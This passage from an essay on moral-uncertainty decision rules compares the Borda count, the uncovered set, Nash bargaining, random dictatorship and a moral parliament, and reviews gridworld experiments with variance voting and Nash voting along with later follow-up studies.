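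Under the Borda count, an option's score on a theory is the number of options the theory ranks below it minus the number it ranks above it. The agent weights each score by its credence in that theory and adds the results. A retrial gets 0.68, acquittal −0.08 and conviction −0.60, so Julia orders a retrial.

MacAskill and colleagues recommend the Borda count for theories that provide only rankings, as they think Kant's does. They support it with cases like Julia's and with two general conditions. Updating Consistency requires that raising the credence in a theory never make the result worse according to that theory. Of the plausible, commonly discussed voting systems, only those that give points for each position in a ranking satisfy it. Cancellation requires all options to tie if, for every pair, the agent thinks the two are equally likely to be better. Of the systems that give points for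 positions, only the Borda count satisfies Cancellation.

Unfortunately, cancellation prevents the Borda count from choosing the compromise action, switching, outright in the double trolley problem when X, the number of people on the main track, is above 2. The theories then rank the actions in opposite orders, which gives scores of 4p − 2 for pushing, 0 for switching and 2 − 4p for doing nothing. The agent pushes when p is above one half and does nothing when p is below one half. All three actions tie when p is exactly one half. The Borda count can still find the compromise in Julia's case.

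MacAskill and colleagues consider the objection that the middle option should win when credence is evenly split. They reply that favoring it would be a kind of risk aversion, and that an agent who should be risk-neutral when theories assign numerical values to options should surely be risk-neutral when theories only rank them. This reply is hard to assess because risk neutrality requires a quantity, and a ranking alone doesn't provide one.

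MacAskill and colleagues reject the Borda count when theories supply numbers, because it ignores them. In their example, three options score 10, 9 and 0 under one theory and 0, 90 and 100 under another, with equal credence in each. The middle option is nearly the best under both theories, but the Borda count ranks all three equally. The gridworld theories also supply numbers, so the Borda count's failure in the double problem is a reason not to use it there, but little evidence of how well it suits theories that only rank options.

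In the doomsday problem, both theories rank the button last, so including it raises the scores of switching and doing nothing by one under each theory, and the boundary stays at one half.

### Splitting an option in two

The Borda count passes that test only because the two theories agree on where the extra option ranks. MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager, Jason, choosing among three applicants: a single mother with no other chance of work, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and a young man from a poor background.

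| Theory | Credence | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | Mother | Graduate | Young man |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | Graduate | Young man | Mother |
| Consequentialism | 40% | Young man | Mother | Graduate |

The Borda scores are 0.2 for the young man, 0 for the mother and −0.2 for the graduate, so Jason hires the young man. If the graduate could start on either Monday or Tuesday, which makes no moral difference, and Jason lists these as two options, the mother's score rises to 0.4 and the young man's falls to 0, so Jason hires the mother. Her score rises because two theories with 70% of the credence rank her above the graduate, and each now gives her a point for each starting day.

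MacAskill's remedy gives each option a size, or measure, as described earlier for variance voting. An option's score then depends on the total size of the options below and above it. If the Monday and Tuesday options each get half the size of the original graduate option, the first set of scores returns.

This doesn't help when an option is really new. Jason has 60% credence that the graduate is better than the young man, so he hires the graduate if the mother withdraws. This violates IIA, because the mother's application changes which of the other two he hires, even though he never hires her.

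The philosopher Christian Tarsney has two objections to the Borda count. The first is that it treats rankings as if they were numbers. In Julia's case, it assumes that the gap between a theory's first and second choices equals the gap between its second and third, but a theory that only ranks options contains no information about the size of those gaps. The second is that it is unclear how to define a measure of an option's size naturally without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. For example, if an option's size depended on how many ways there were to carry it out, a more flexible starting date could still decide whom Jason hires.

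### The uncovered set

Tarsney's alternative uses only comparisons between pairs of options. Option A beats option B if the agent has more credence that A is better than B than that A is worse. Leaving ties aside, A covers B if A beats B and every option that B beats. The uncovered set contains every option that no other option covers, and the agent may choose any of them.

A retrial beats both of Julia's other options, so it covers them and is the only member of the uncovered set. With two theories, the option favoured by the theory with more credence beats every other option, so the rule again gives the same results as My Favourite Theory in both trolley problems. In Jason's case, the mother beats the graduate, the graduate beats the young man, and the young man beats the mother. None covers another, so the rule leaves all three in the set, and it still does if the graduate has two possible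 starting days.

The uncovered set is a Condorcet method, so it selects the option that beats every other whenever there is one. MacAskill and colleagues reject such methods because they violate Updating Consistency. Their example is Jane, a military commander who has four options and credence in five moral theories.

| Credence | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 5/16 | A, B, C, D |
| 3/16 | D, A, B, C |
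| 3/16 | D, A, C, B |
| 4/16 | B, C, D, A |
| 1/16 | C, D, B, A |

The Simpson–Kramer method, a popular Condorcet method, picks the option whose worst defeat is the smallest, which is D. If a new argument raises Jane's credence in the last theory to one quarter, reducing her other credences proportionally, the method picks B instead. The last theory ranks B below D, so Jane's greater confidence in it has produced a worse result by that theory's ranking.

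The uncovered set does better here. It contains A, B and D before the change, and afterwards C, the option that the last theory ranks first, replaces B. MacAskill and colleagues cite a proof that every Condorcet method violates the condition in some case, but Tarsney argues that his rule mostly avoids the force of the objection, and Jane's case supports his argument. However, the rule sometimes leaves the agent with several options and no guidance on how to choose between them. It also violates IIA, because when the mother withdraws from Jason's competition, the young man drops out of the set.

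### Bargaining with credences as weights

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the theories as parties to a negotiation and apply John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem. The agent chooses the action, or the lottery over actions, with the highest value of

∏ᵢ (Wᵢ(a) − dᵢ)^Cᵢ,

where Wᵢ(a) is the choiceworthiness of a under theory i and Cᵢ is the credence in that theory. The number dᵢ is the theory's disagreement point, the level from which the rule measures its gains. No theory may end up below it.

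Rescaling a theory does not change the result, as with the products of gains described earlier. Splitting a theory into two identical copies does not change it either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

In bargaining between people, the disagreement point is what happens if the talks fail. Moral theories negotiate only metaphorically, so they have no such outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates for the disagreement point, including the worst available result for each theory, the expected result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide, and a fixed action such as doing nothing. In a trolley problem, using doing nothing as the disagreement point would give deontology a veto, because deontology ranks doing nothing first and so can't gain from any other action.

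Suppose Nash bargaining sets the disagreement point at each theory's worst result among the undominated options. In the classic problem with ten people on the track, an agent that switches with probability q gives utilitarianism a gain of 9q and deontology a gain of 1 − q. The product of these gains, each raised to the power of the agent's credence in that theory, is highest when q equals its credence in utilitarianism. The agent would therefore switch with the same probability whether two people or a thousand were on the track.

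With a third action, the rule can find compromises. In the double problem with ten people, the gains are 9 and 0 for pushing, 8 and 3 for switching, and 0 and 4 for doing nothing. The agent always switches when p is between 0.25 and 0.89. Above that range it mixes switching with pushing, and below it mixes switching with doing nothing. The range is 0.25 to 0.75 with five people and 0.25 to 0.50 with three. These ranges are close to those of variance voting when it treats each X separately. The lower limit stays at 0.25, so putting more people on the track doesn't reduce the credence in utilitarianism required to rule out doing nothing.

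Nash's solution satisfies his own independence condition, which holds the disagreement point fixed, but the IIA test in the gridworlds lets that point change. If the large man were absent from the double problem, an agent with 30% credence in utilitarianism would do nothing with 70% probability and switch with 30% probability. When he is present, the agent always switches and never pushes him. His presence makes a much worse result possible for deontology, so switching now counts as a gain for deontology.

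The doomsday button has a similar effect if the disagreement point is the worst result of any option, including dominated ones. With ten people on the track, the agent does nothing whenever p is below 0.76 and switches with certainty only when p is above 0.79. If doomsday harmed 300,000 people instead of 300, and its score under deontology stayed the same, the agent would do nothing even with 99% credence in utilitarianism. Disagreement would be so bad according to utilitarianism that the theory would have almost no bargaining power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recognise that some disagreement points lead to such fanaticism.

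They therefore prefer to exclude dominated options. In their example, a foundation receives applications to fund cash transfers, a vegan leaflet campaign and the eradication of a disease, and then a hopeless application to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals. The rat research should clearly make no difference to which of the others the foundation funds. But if credence is split evenly between a utilitarianism that counts all species and one that counts only humans, including the rat research would move the money from disease eradication to cash transfers.

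As with variance voting, leaving out dominated options stops working if the agent has 1% credence in a third theory that favours doomsday and is indifferent between the other actions. If the agent never presses the button, the third theory gains nothing, so its factor in the product is zero and the whole product is zero. Under the formula, the best lottery has the agent press the button with a probability of exactly 1%. This seems to me a more serious fault than any distortion of the boundary between switching and doing nothing.

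### One bargain or many

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worry mainly about the scope of the bargain. In their example, Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. The donation matters far more under utilitarianism, and the killing matters far more under common-sense morality.

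| Jenny's combined choice | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny tosses a fair coin twice, and the expected result is 0 under both theories. If they bargain over both decisions together, she lets the two die and funds work on extinction risk, so each theory gets its way on the decision where it has more at stake, and the result is worth 9 under both.

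The theories should therefore bargain over everything at once, but nobody can list a lifetime's decisions, and any smaller bundle seems arbitrary. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that MEC doesn't have this problem as long as every theory treats the decisions as separable. They are right if the exchange rate between the theories stays fixed. If Jenny instead equalised the theories' variances within each two-way choice, both choices would be ties and she would again lose the combination that both theories favour. The objection therefore supports a fixed scale rather than MEC in general.

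They compare bargaining with MEC when it uses what they call a structural scale, which equalises some measure of the theories' spread, such as the range or variance. The two approaches seem to them about equally good at ignoring dominated options. Bargaining is somewhat more resistant to fanaticism, but they aren't sure that fanaticism is always a fault. They tentatively conclude that at least one version of MEC is better, because of Jenny's problem and the way bargaining treats risk.

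### Dividing resources by credence

The problem with risk appears when there is a budget to divide. One simple proposal gives each theory a share equal to its credence and spends that share on whatever the theory ranks first. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that many donors torn between relieving poverty and helping animals feel strongly drawn to splitting their money.

MEC recommends a split if each cause yields less per pound as it receives more. If returns are constant, MEC recommends giving everything to one cause, unless the two tie. Nash bargaining recommends a split even when returns are constant. If the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory, the shares equal the credences, by the same calculation that produced the weighted coin in the classic trolley problem.

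The bargaining formula depends only on expected choiceworthiness, so it is indifferent between splitting the money 60 to 40 and tossing a weighted coin for the whole sum. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin. Bargaining therefore doesn't capture what attracts these donors to splitting. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suspect that either returns really do diminish or the intuition in favor of splitting is mistaken.

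Dividing the budget in proportion to credence is easy, needs no common unit, and prevents a theory with small credence from taking over. But the shares don't respond to stakes. A theory with 20% credence gets 20% of the money even in a year when an opportunity is exceptional according to that theory. Spending each share separately can also violate Pareto. Suppose two theories have equal credence, and each values its favourite project at 10 per pound, the other's favourite at nothing, and a third project at 9. Splitting the budget between the two favourites is worth 5 per pound under each theory, while spending it all on the third project is worth 9 under both.

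In a trolley problem, the only thing to divide among moral theories is control over the decision. An agent could follow each theory for a share of its decisions, most obviously by picking the theory at random each time.

### Choosing a theory at random

Under random dictatorship, the agent picks a theory with probability equal to its credence in that theory and does what the theory ranks first. In the double problem, it pushes the man with probability p and otherwise does nothing. In the doomsday problem, it switches with probability p whether or not there is a button. Adding an action changes the outcome only when the agent picks a theory that ranks the new action first.

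Allan Gibbard showed in 1977 that the rule is the only voting system involving chance that satisfies a set of conditions closely related to Arrow's. But in the earlier example with scores of 0, 99 and 100, it can never choose the middle action. The rule satisfies Pareto for actions, because the agent never takes an action that every theory ranks below the same alternative. However, the lottery it produces can be worse under every theory than an available action, as it is in that example when the credences are equal.

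Ecoffet and Lehman raise an objection that also applies to voting systems that use chance and can compromise. Suppose two theories that together have 99.9% of the credence regard an action, such as shutting down the entire internet forever, as a catastrophe, and a theory with 0.1% credence strongly favours it. Any random rule that gives theories influence in proportion to their credence must sometimes take that action. The chance is small in a single decision, but the chance of taking the action at least once is about even after 693 independent draws and over 99% after 5,000. An agent that drew lots at every step would reach these numbers quickly.

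The agent could draw a theory at random only once, before it starts, and follow it from then on. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would be enough. Different teams would deploy many agents, each making its own draw. Whenever a designer revised the credences, the agent would presumably have to draw again. A single draw also leaves a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that theories with 99.9% of the credence oppose.

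### A parliament that expects a lottery

Newberry and Ord try to keep the benefits of choosing at random without ever doing so. In their approach, which Nick Bostrom first suggested, each theory has delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to its credence. The delegates negotiate and trade votes, then each votes for one option. The delegates believe that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins.

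Because delegates expect a lottery, even a large majority has a reason to compromise, since any vote for an option it dislikes seems to give that option a chance of winning. When ten people are on the track in the double problem, delegates who voted for their favourites would expect a lottery between pushing and doing nothing. Delegates of both theories would rather all vote for switching if p is between 0.25 and 0.89, which is the same band as under Nash bargaining. The two bands match for any number of people above 7/3. Switching isn't a firm prediction, however, because Newberry and Ord don't specify how negotiations end, and the delegates might instead divide their votes between switching and pushing.

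The classic problem has no middle option, so the parliament follows the theory with more credence. The doomsday button doesn't change this outcome, because no delegate votes for it. In Kira's case, Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on lentil curry, because those who object strongly to pork or clams would bargain hard to keep them off the menu.

Taking the most popular option at the end also prevents a theory with 0.1% credence from setting off doomsday. But the delegates don't know that this is how the vote will be decided. If doomsday would kill ten million people, the utilitarian delegates believe that a 0.1% share of the vote for it would kill 10,000 people on average, and they should concede almost anything to change those votes. A theory with tiny credence could gain a great deal from a threat that would never be carried out. Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament resists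 fanaticism because a theory gets no more delegates by claiming higher stakes, but this doesn't protect the parliament from a theory whose preferences others find terrifying.

Newberry and Ord acknowledge that voting creates a different problem. If three theories have equal credence and their rankings of three options combine into a cycle, the parliament chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. When it meets separately for each decision, it can choose a sequence that every theory ranks below another available sequence. Gustafsson raises a similar objection to My Favourite Option and the Borda count. A parliament that considered all decisions together would avoid this, but it is practically impossible to work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord suggest using common sense to choose which decisions to convene it for, which makes the rule usable but leaves Jenny's problem unsolved.

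### The rules side by side

In the table, "proved" means that the entry follows from the rule's definition, "example" that a particular case shows it, and "conjectured" that it depends on an unproved assumption about how the rule would work. One example is enough to show that a rule can compromise or that it violates a condition. The entries do not cover ties. The table omits the trimmed-mean and highest-median rules because they need a common scale. The entries for Nash voting assume an absolute cost.

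| Rule | Stakes sensitivity | Compromise | IIA | Pareto | Unaffected by rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC, fixed common scale | yes (proved) | yes (example) | yes (proved) | yes (proved) | no (example) |
| Variance voting, averaged over an agent's situations | yes (example) | yes (example) | no (example) | yes (proved) | yes (proved) |
| Variance voting, fixed library | yes (example) | yes (example) | yes (proved) | yes (proved) | yes (proved) |
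| Nash voting | only across linked decisions (example) | only without a majority (example) | no (example) | no (example) | yes (proved) |
| My Favourite Theory | no (proved) | no (proved) | yes (proved) | yes (proved) | yes (proved) |
| My Favourite Option | no (proved) | no (proved) | no (example) | yes (proved) | yes (proved) |
| Borda count | no (proved) | yes (example) | no (example) | yes (proved) | yes (proved) |
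| Uncovered set | no (proved) | yes (example) | no (example) | yes (proved) | yes (proved) |
| Nash bargaining, worst undominated results as disagreement point | not with two options (proved); partly with more (example) | yes (example) | no (example) | within one decision (proved); not across separate ones (example) | yes (proved) |
| Dividing resources by credence | no (proved) | only by splitting (proved) | yes (proved) | no (example) | yes (proved) |
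| Random dictatorship | no (proved) | no (proved) | yes (proved) | for actions (proved); not for lotteries (example) | yes (proved) |
| Parliament | only across linked decisions (conjectured) | yes (conjectured) | no (example) | within one decision (conjectured) | yes (conjectured) |

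## What the gridworld tests can and cannot show

Most of the thresholds so far come from calculations that treat a trolley problem as a single decision. Ecoffet and Lehman (July 2021) got theirs from trained agents. Training can reveal things that the calculations leave out, but it also introduces errors, and the two aren't always easy to tell apart.

### One training run per plot

Each agent trained for 10 million time steps. At the start of every episode, the program drew X, the number of people on the main track, uniformly between 1 and 10. Ecoffet and Lehman plotted the decision boundary every 500,000 steps, producing 20 plots per run, and normally published the last. The networks had only two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units, and every run took less than a day on one processor. Ecoffet and Lehman chose settings such as the learning rate "somewhat arbitrarily" early on and did little tuning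 afterwards.

Only one agent was trained for each variant, because the plots were intended to be qualitative. The 90,000 points on a plot all come from the same networks, so they aren't independent tests. A second run with different random starting weights might have put the boundary somewhere else. This hardly matters for the level line that Nash voting produced in the classic problem, since a short proof gives the same line. It matters more for the ragged boundary with two linked trolley problems, where there is no exact answer for comparison.

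### Where training did not settle

In ten experiments, the boundary kept moving during training. Nine of them used Nash voting, five of those with a quadratic cost. The boundary was least stable in the double trolley problem run twice on a single budget. Ecoffet and Lehman chose by eye which plots of the unstable results to show in their main text, but they also published all 20 plots for each of the ten experiments.

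More training might not have helped, because voters with one budget for several decisions may have to randomise between spending most of it now and saving most of it. During training, each voter drew its votes from a normal distribution, which has a single peak and so represents such a strategy badly. The program then plotted the average vote instead of random draws, so the plots cannot show an equilibrium that requires random votes. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium, possibly with random votes, if votes and X can each take only finitely many values. The failed runs are therefore better evidence about the training method than about whether an equilibrium exists.

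Variance voting was much more stable, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. The Nash voters learned with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts a policy directly, in batches of 4,096 steps. The variance voting networks learned to estimate values, in batches of 32. Some of the difference in stability could come from these training choices rather than the voting rules.

Variance voting was unstable in one experiment, the guard trolley problem, although Ecoffet and Lehman also write that it converged in all their examples. The boundary moved back and forth around an equilibrium, and they suggest that gradually lowering the learning rate might have stopped this. Near the boundary, a small error in the votes is enough to make the agent tell the pointless lie again.

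### A problem in which Variance-SARSA cycles for ever

Better training wouldn't always make variance voting settle. In Ecoffet and Lehman's counterexample, the agent has equal credence in two theories and first goes left or right. Going left is worth 0 under Theory 1 and 100 under Theory 2, and going right is worth the reverse. The agent then makes a second choice, on which the theories agree. If it went left, the worse action is worth 4 points less than the better one under Theory 1 and 20 points less under Theory 2. If it went right, these differences are swapped. The agent never takes the worse action, but that action's value still affects the variances.

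If the current policy is to go left, the agent visits the first choice and the left-hand follow-up equally often, so each theory's variance is the average of its variances at those two points. At the first choice, the variance is 2,500 for both theories. At the follow-up, it is 4 for Theory 1 and 100 for Theory 2, so the averages are 1,252 and 1,300.

Both theories have 100 points at stake in the first choice, but Theory 1 has the smaller variance, so its vote is slightly larger. The votes total about 0.013 for going right and −0.013 for going left, so the agent switches to going right. It now visits the right-hand follow-up, where the losses are swapped. Theory 2 therefore has the smaller variance, and the agent switches back to going left.

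With these numbers, the cycle occurs only if the credence in Theory 1 is between about 49.5% and 50.5%. If the larger cost in each follow-up were 100 instead of 20, the range would be 41% to 59%. The cycle occurs because unused actions affect the exchange rate between theories, as in the doomsday problem, but here the agent's own policy determines which unused actions count.

The proposed remedy is to go left or right with equal probability. Both variances are then 1,276, the votes tie, and the agent has no reason to change. If it went left more often, Theory 1's variance would fall below Theory 2's, which would push it back towards going right. Ecoffet and Lehman outline an algorithm, Variance-PG, that would learn such probabilities by making an action more or less likely according to its variance vote. They conjecture that it would always converge if training were perfect, but they report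 no experiments with it.

Randomising among actions in this way is safer than picking a theory at random, because at equilibrium the agent would randomise only among actions that tie for first place in the vote. But a fixed library of situations would stop the cycle without any randomising.

### What the payoff tables already imply

For a single decision, a table of choiceworthiness values, the credences and the voting rule are enough to work out what the agent should do. Both of Nash voting's failures can be worked out this way, as can the doomsday button's effect on variance voting, given how X varies. In these cases, training mainly showed that the networks had learned to follow the rule.

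Longer episodes with a learning agent can show things the calculations don't, such as how well a voter will save its budget when it doesn't know what is coming, or how often an agent will act on a false expectation about its own later choices, as it did in the guard problem. A designer also wouldn't have discovered the instability of Nash voting from the payoff tables alone.

### Two theories and one example per property

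In their talk slides, Ecoffet and Lehman summarize their results for the two rules in a table of ticks and crosses. Each mark comes from a single kind of trolley problem.

The crosses are more informative than the ticks because one counterexample refutes a general claim. The doomsday problem proves that variance voting, as defined in the paper, can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Nash voting has a tick for IIA, but the earlier example with three theories and four actions shows that it can violate IIA too. Variance voting's tick for stakes sensitivity is also limited, because the rule's thresholds depend on the range of X. A failure counts against a rule only if the rule caused it, rather than imperfect training.

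The tests use only two theories, so one of them has a majority unless the credences are exactly equal. This means the tests can't show vote-splitting or smaller theories outvoting a larger one together. The results also depend on values set by hand. With a different deontological score for doomsday, variance voting might have seemed to pass the IIA test.

Ecoffet and Lehman present the work as a starting point and call for experiments in more realistic settings. They suggest adapting existing video games by adding functions that score how the agent treats the other characters. Real applications would also need classifiers that recognise morally relevant events, such as injuries, emotional responses and illegal acts.

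### Reruns of the trolley experiments

Later researchers have reused the gridworlds, mostly for work on self-driving cars. In *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Thapa, Griffith and Rathore trained agents under both rules on the classic problem and on a double problem without the large man. That version of the double problem has only two outcomes, so it can't test compromise.

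The results in the classic problem agree with the earlier ones. Nash voting switched at a credence of one half, whatever the number of people. Variance voting always did nothing once credence in deontology exceeded about 60%. The one-decision calculation gives 63% for ten people, so it seems to describe the trained agents fairly well if X again went up to ten.

Training can distort a test's result, as it may have done for the Nash agent in the altered double problem. With two people on each track, utilitarianism is indifferent, so the agent should follow deontology and do nothing at any credence in deontology above zero. It did nothing only when that credence exceeded about 20%. Thapa and colleagues attribute this to the values the theories assign, but a likelier explanation is that the exact boundary jumps from zero to one half at this point, and neural networks tend to smooth over jumps.

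They also tried to base the credences on public opinion, using data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected some 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should save. They estimated a separate credence in utilitarianism for each number of people on the track. This confuses credence with stakes, because the probability that utilitarianism is right can't depend on how many people are on a track. If the credence rises with the number of people, even a rule that ignores stakes will seem to respond to them.

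In a 2025 conference paper, *Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues added a third theory to the 2021 code: justice, which takes account of whether the people at risk are crossing legally. They also added boards with a person crossing illegally or an animal on the side track. When each episode contained one decision, the number of people still didn't affect the choice under Nash voting, but it did under variance voting. They recommend variance voting for both single and repeated decisions.

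That recommendation is based mostly on stakes sensitivity. The two new boards offer only two outcomes each, and Pradhan and colleagues report no test in which none of the three theories has a majority. They list a doomsday action as a test of IIA but give no result for it. In their version of deontology, doomsday scores −100 instead of −10. By the earlier calculation for the original two theories, that change would reverse the button's effect when ten people are on the track.

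### Systems built on other methods

In *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) used language models instead of gridworlds. They trained one model each for utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and gave the three theories equal credence. They call their method maximising expected choiceworthiness, but it is a form of variance voting because they divide each model's scores by their standard deviation.

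Takeshita and colleagues would ideally have computed the standard deviations over a representative set of actions, but they found such a set hard to choose and used only the options at hand. As with any narrow normalisation, a choice between two options is then decided by majority vote. They compared the combined judgments with common-sense morality and with the views of three philosophy doctoral students. Those comparisons can show whether the verdicts seem sensible, but not whether the method has any of the formal properties.

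*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) introduced another approach, the Multi-Moral Markov Decision Process, which uses neither credences nor learning. Like the gridworlds, it has states, actions and probabilities of moving between states, but a theory's evaluation of what happens need not be a number. It can be, for example, whether the agent broke a rule. The designer ranks the theories by priority, and several can share a rank.

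The test case is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In a simplified version, waiting two hours for a delivery gives Hal a 16% chance of survival. If each death scores −10, the expected utility of waiting is −8.4. Stealing puts Carla at risk too, but its expected utility is higher, at −5. Utilitarianism therefore favours stealing, while an absolute rule against theft favours waiting.

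The planner chooses between policies by checking whether each possible outcome would give grounds for regret. Suppose Hal waits and dies. He has grounds for regret under utilitarianism, because stealing could have turned out better and he could have known beforehand that it had better prospects. Regret under one theory doesn't count if the policy Hal followed is better according to a higher-ranked theory. The planner adds up the probabilities of the regrets that count to get a policy's "non-acceptability", and selects the policy with the lowest total.

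The full test lasts 200 minutes, in ten-minute steps, and includes the chance of being caught and the option of leaving money for Carla. Kolker and colleagues tried seven combinations of theories and rankings. The table shows the five that leave out the cost of Hal's actions. One theory is based only on Hal's welfare and another only on Carla's.

| Theories and ranking | Hal's expected utility | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability |
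|---|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.109 |
| Carla above Hal | −10.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Hal above Carla | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing equal | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.237 |
| Hal and a ban on uncompensated stealing equal, Carla below | −8.93 | −1.10 | 0.147 |

Hal stays at home only when Carla's theory ranks first. Kolker and colleagues attribute the drop in non-acceptability from 0.237 to 0.147 to the compensation, but Carla's theory also ranks lower in the last row. When there was no rule about stealing, lowering its rank was enough to reduce non-acceptability from 0.109 to zero, so the compensation may not explain the whole drop.

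The gridworld tests did not cover stakes sensitivity or IIA, but simple cases show how the method would perform on both. The paper defines non-acceptability both as a probability of regret for each theory and as a probability-weighted count of objections. It treats these definitions as equivalent, but they differ when a theory prefers several alternatives to the same policy. If outcomes are certain and all theories have the same rank, the probability version selects the policy that the most theories rank first, as My Favourite Option does when credences are equal, and the counting version is the Borda count with equal credences. Both rules ignore stakes and can violate IIA. In the classic trolley problem, switching and doing nothing would tie whether two people or a million were on the main track. Ranking one theory higher breaks the tie, but that theory's preferred option is then chosen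 however little the theory has at stake.

The planner satisfies Pareto because it discards any policy that is worse than another under some theory and no better under the rest. It also avoids training instability because it computes its answer from a known model of the world. It solves the insulin problem, which has only 286 combinations of state and time, in less than a tenth of a second, but Kolker and colleagues expect the time and memory required to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems.

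### What a stronger test would measure

The trolley gridworlds are small enough that a planner could probably compute exactly what variance voting recommends, or at least check whether a policy is stable. Researchers could then train agents several times on the same problems and compare their policies with the exact answer. Any difference would be a training error, while any fault in the exact answer would come from the voting rule itself. Nash voting is harder to solve exactly, but limiting votes to a few sizes would make this easier.

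A stronger test would also use many randomly generated decision problems, each with at least three theories and often with none holding a majority of the credence. It would change one thing at a time in each problem, such as raising one theory's stake, multiplying all of that theory's values by ten, duplicating an action or adding a new one. It would record how often the agent's choice changed when it shouldn't have, and how much value was lost under each theory as a result. If 300 independent problems produced no violations, we could be 95% confident that the rule fails in less than about 1% of problems of that kind. The rule might still fail often on other kinds of problems, so the test should include rare disasters and generate its problems differently from those used in training.

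The researchers would have to decide in advance which added actions ought to be irrelevant. Szabo and Modgil describe a self-driving car in a tunnel that must either hit three pedestrians or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. They argue that the fatal swerve may no longer be morally required if the tunnel is wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall instead, risking injury to the passenger and serious injury to one pedestrian. On that view, an option can matter even if the agent doesn't take it. A test should therefore report results for intermediate options, such as scraping the wall, separately from those for options that every theory ranks last.
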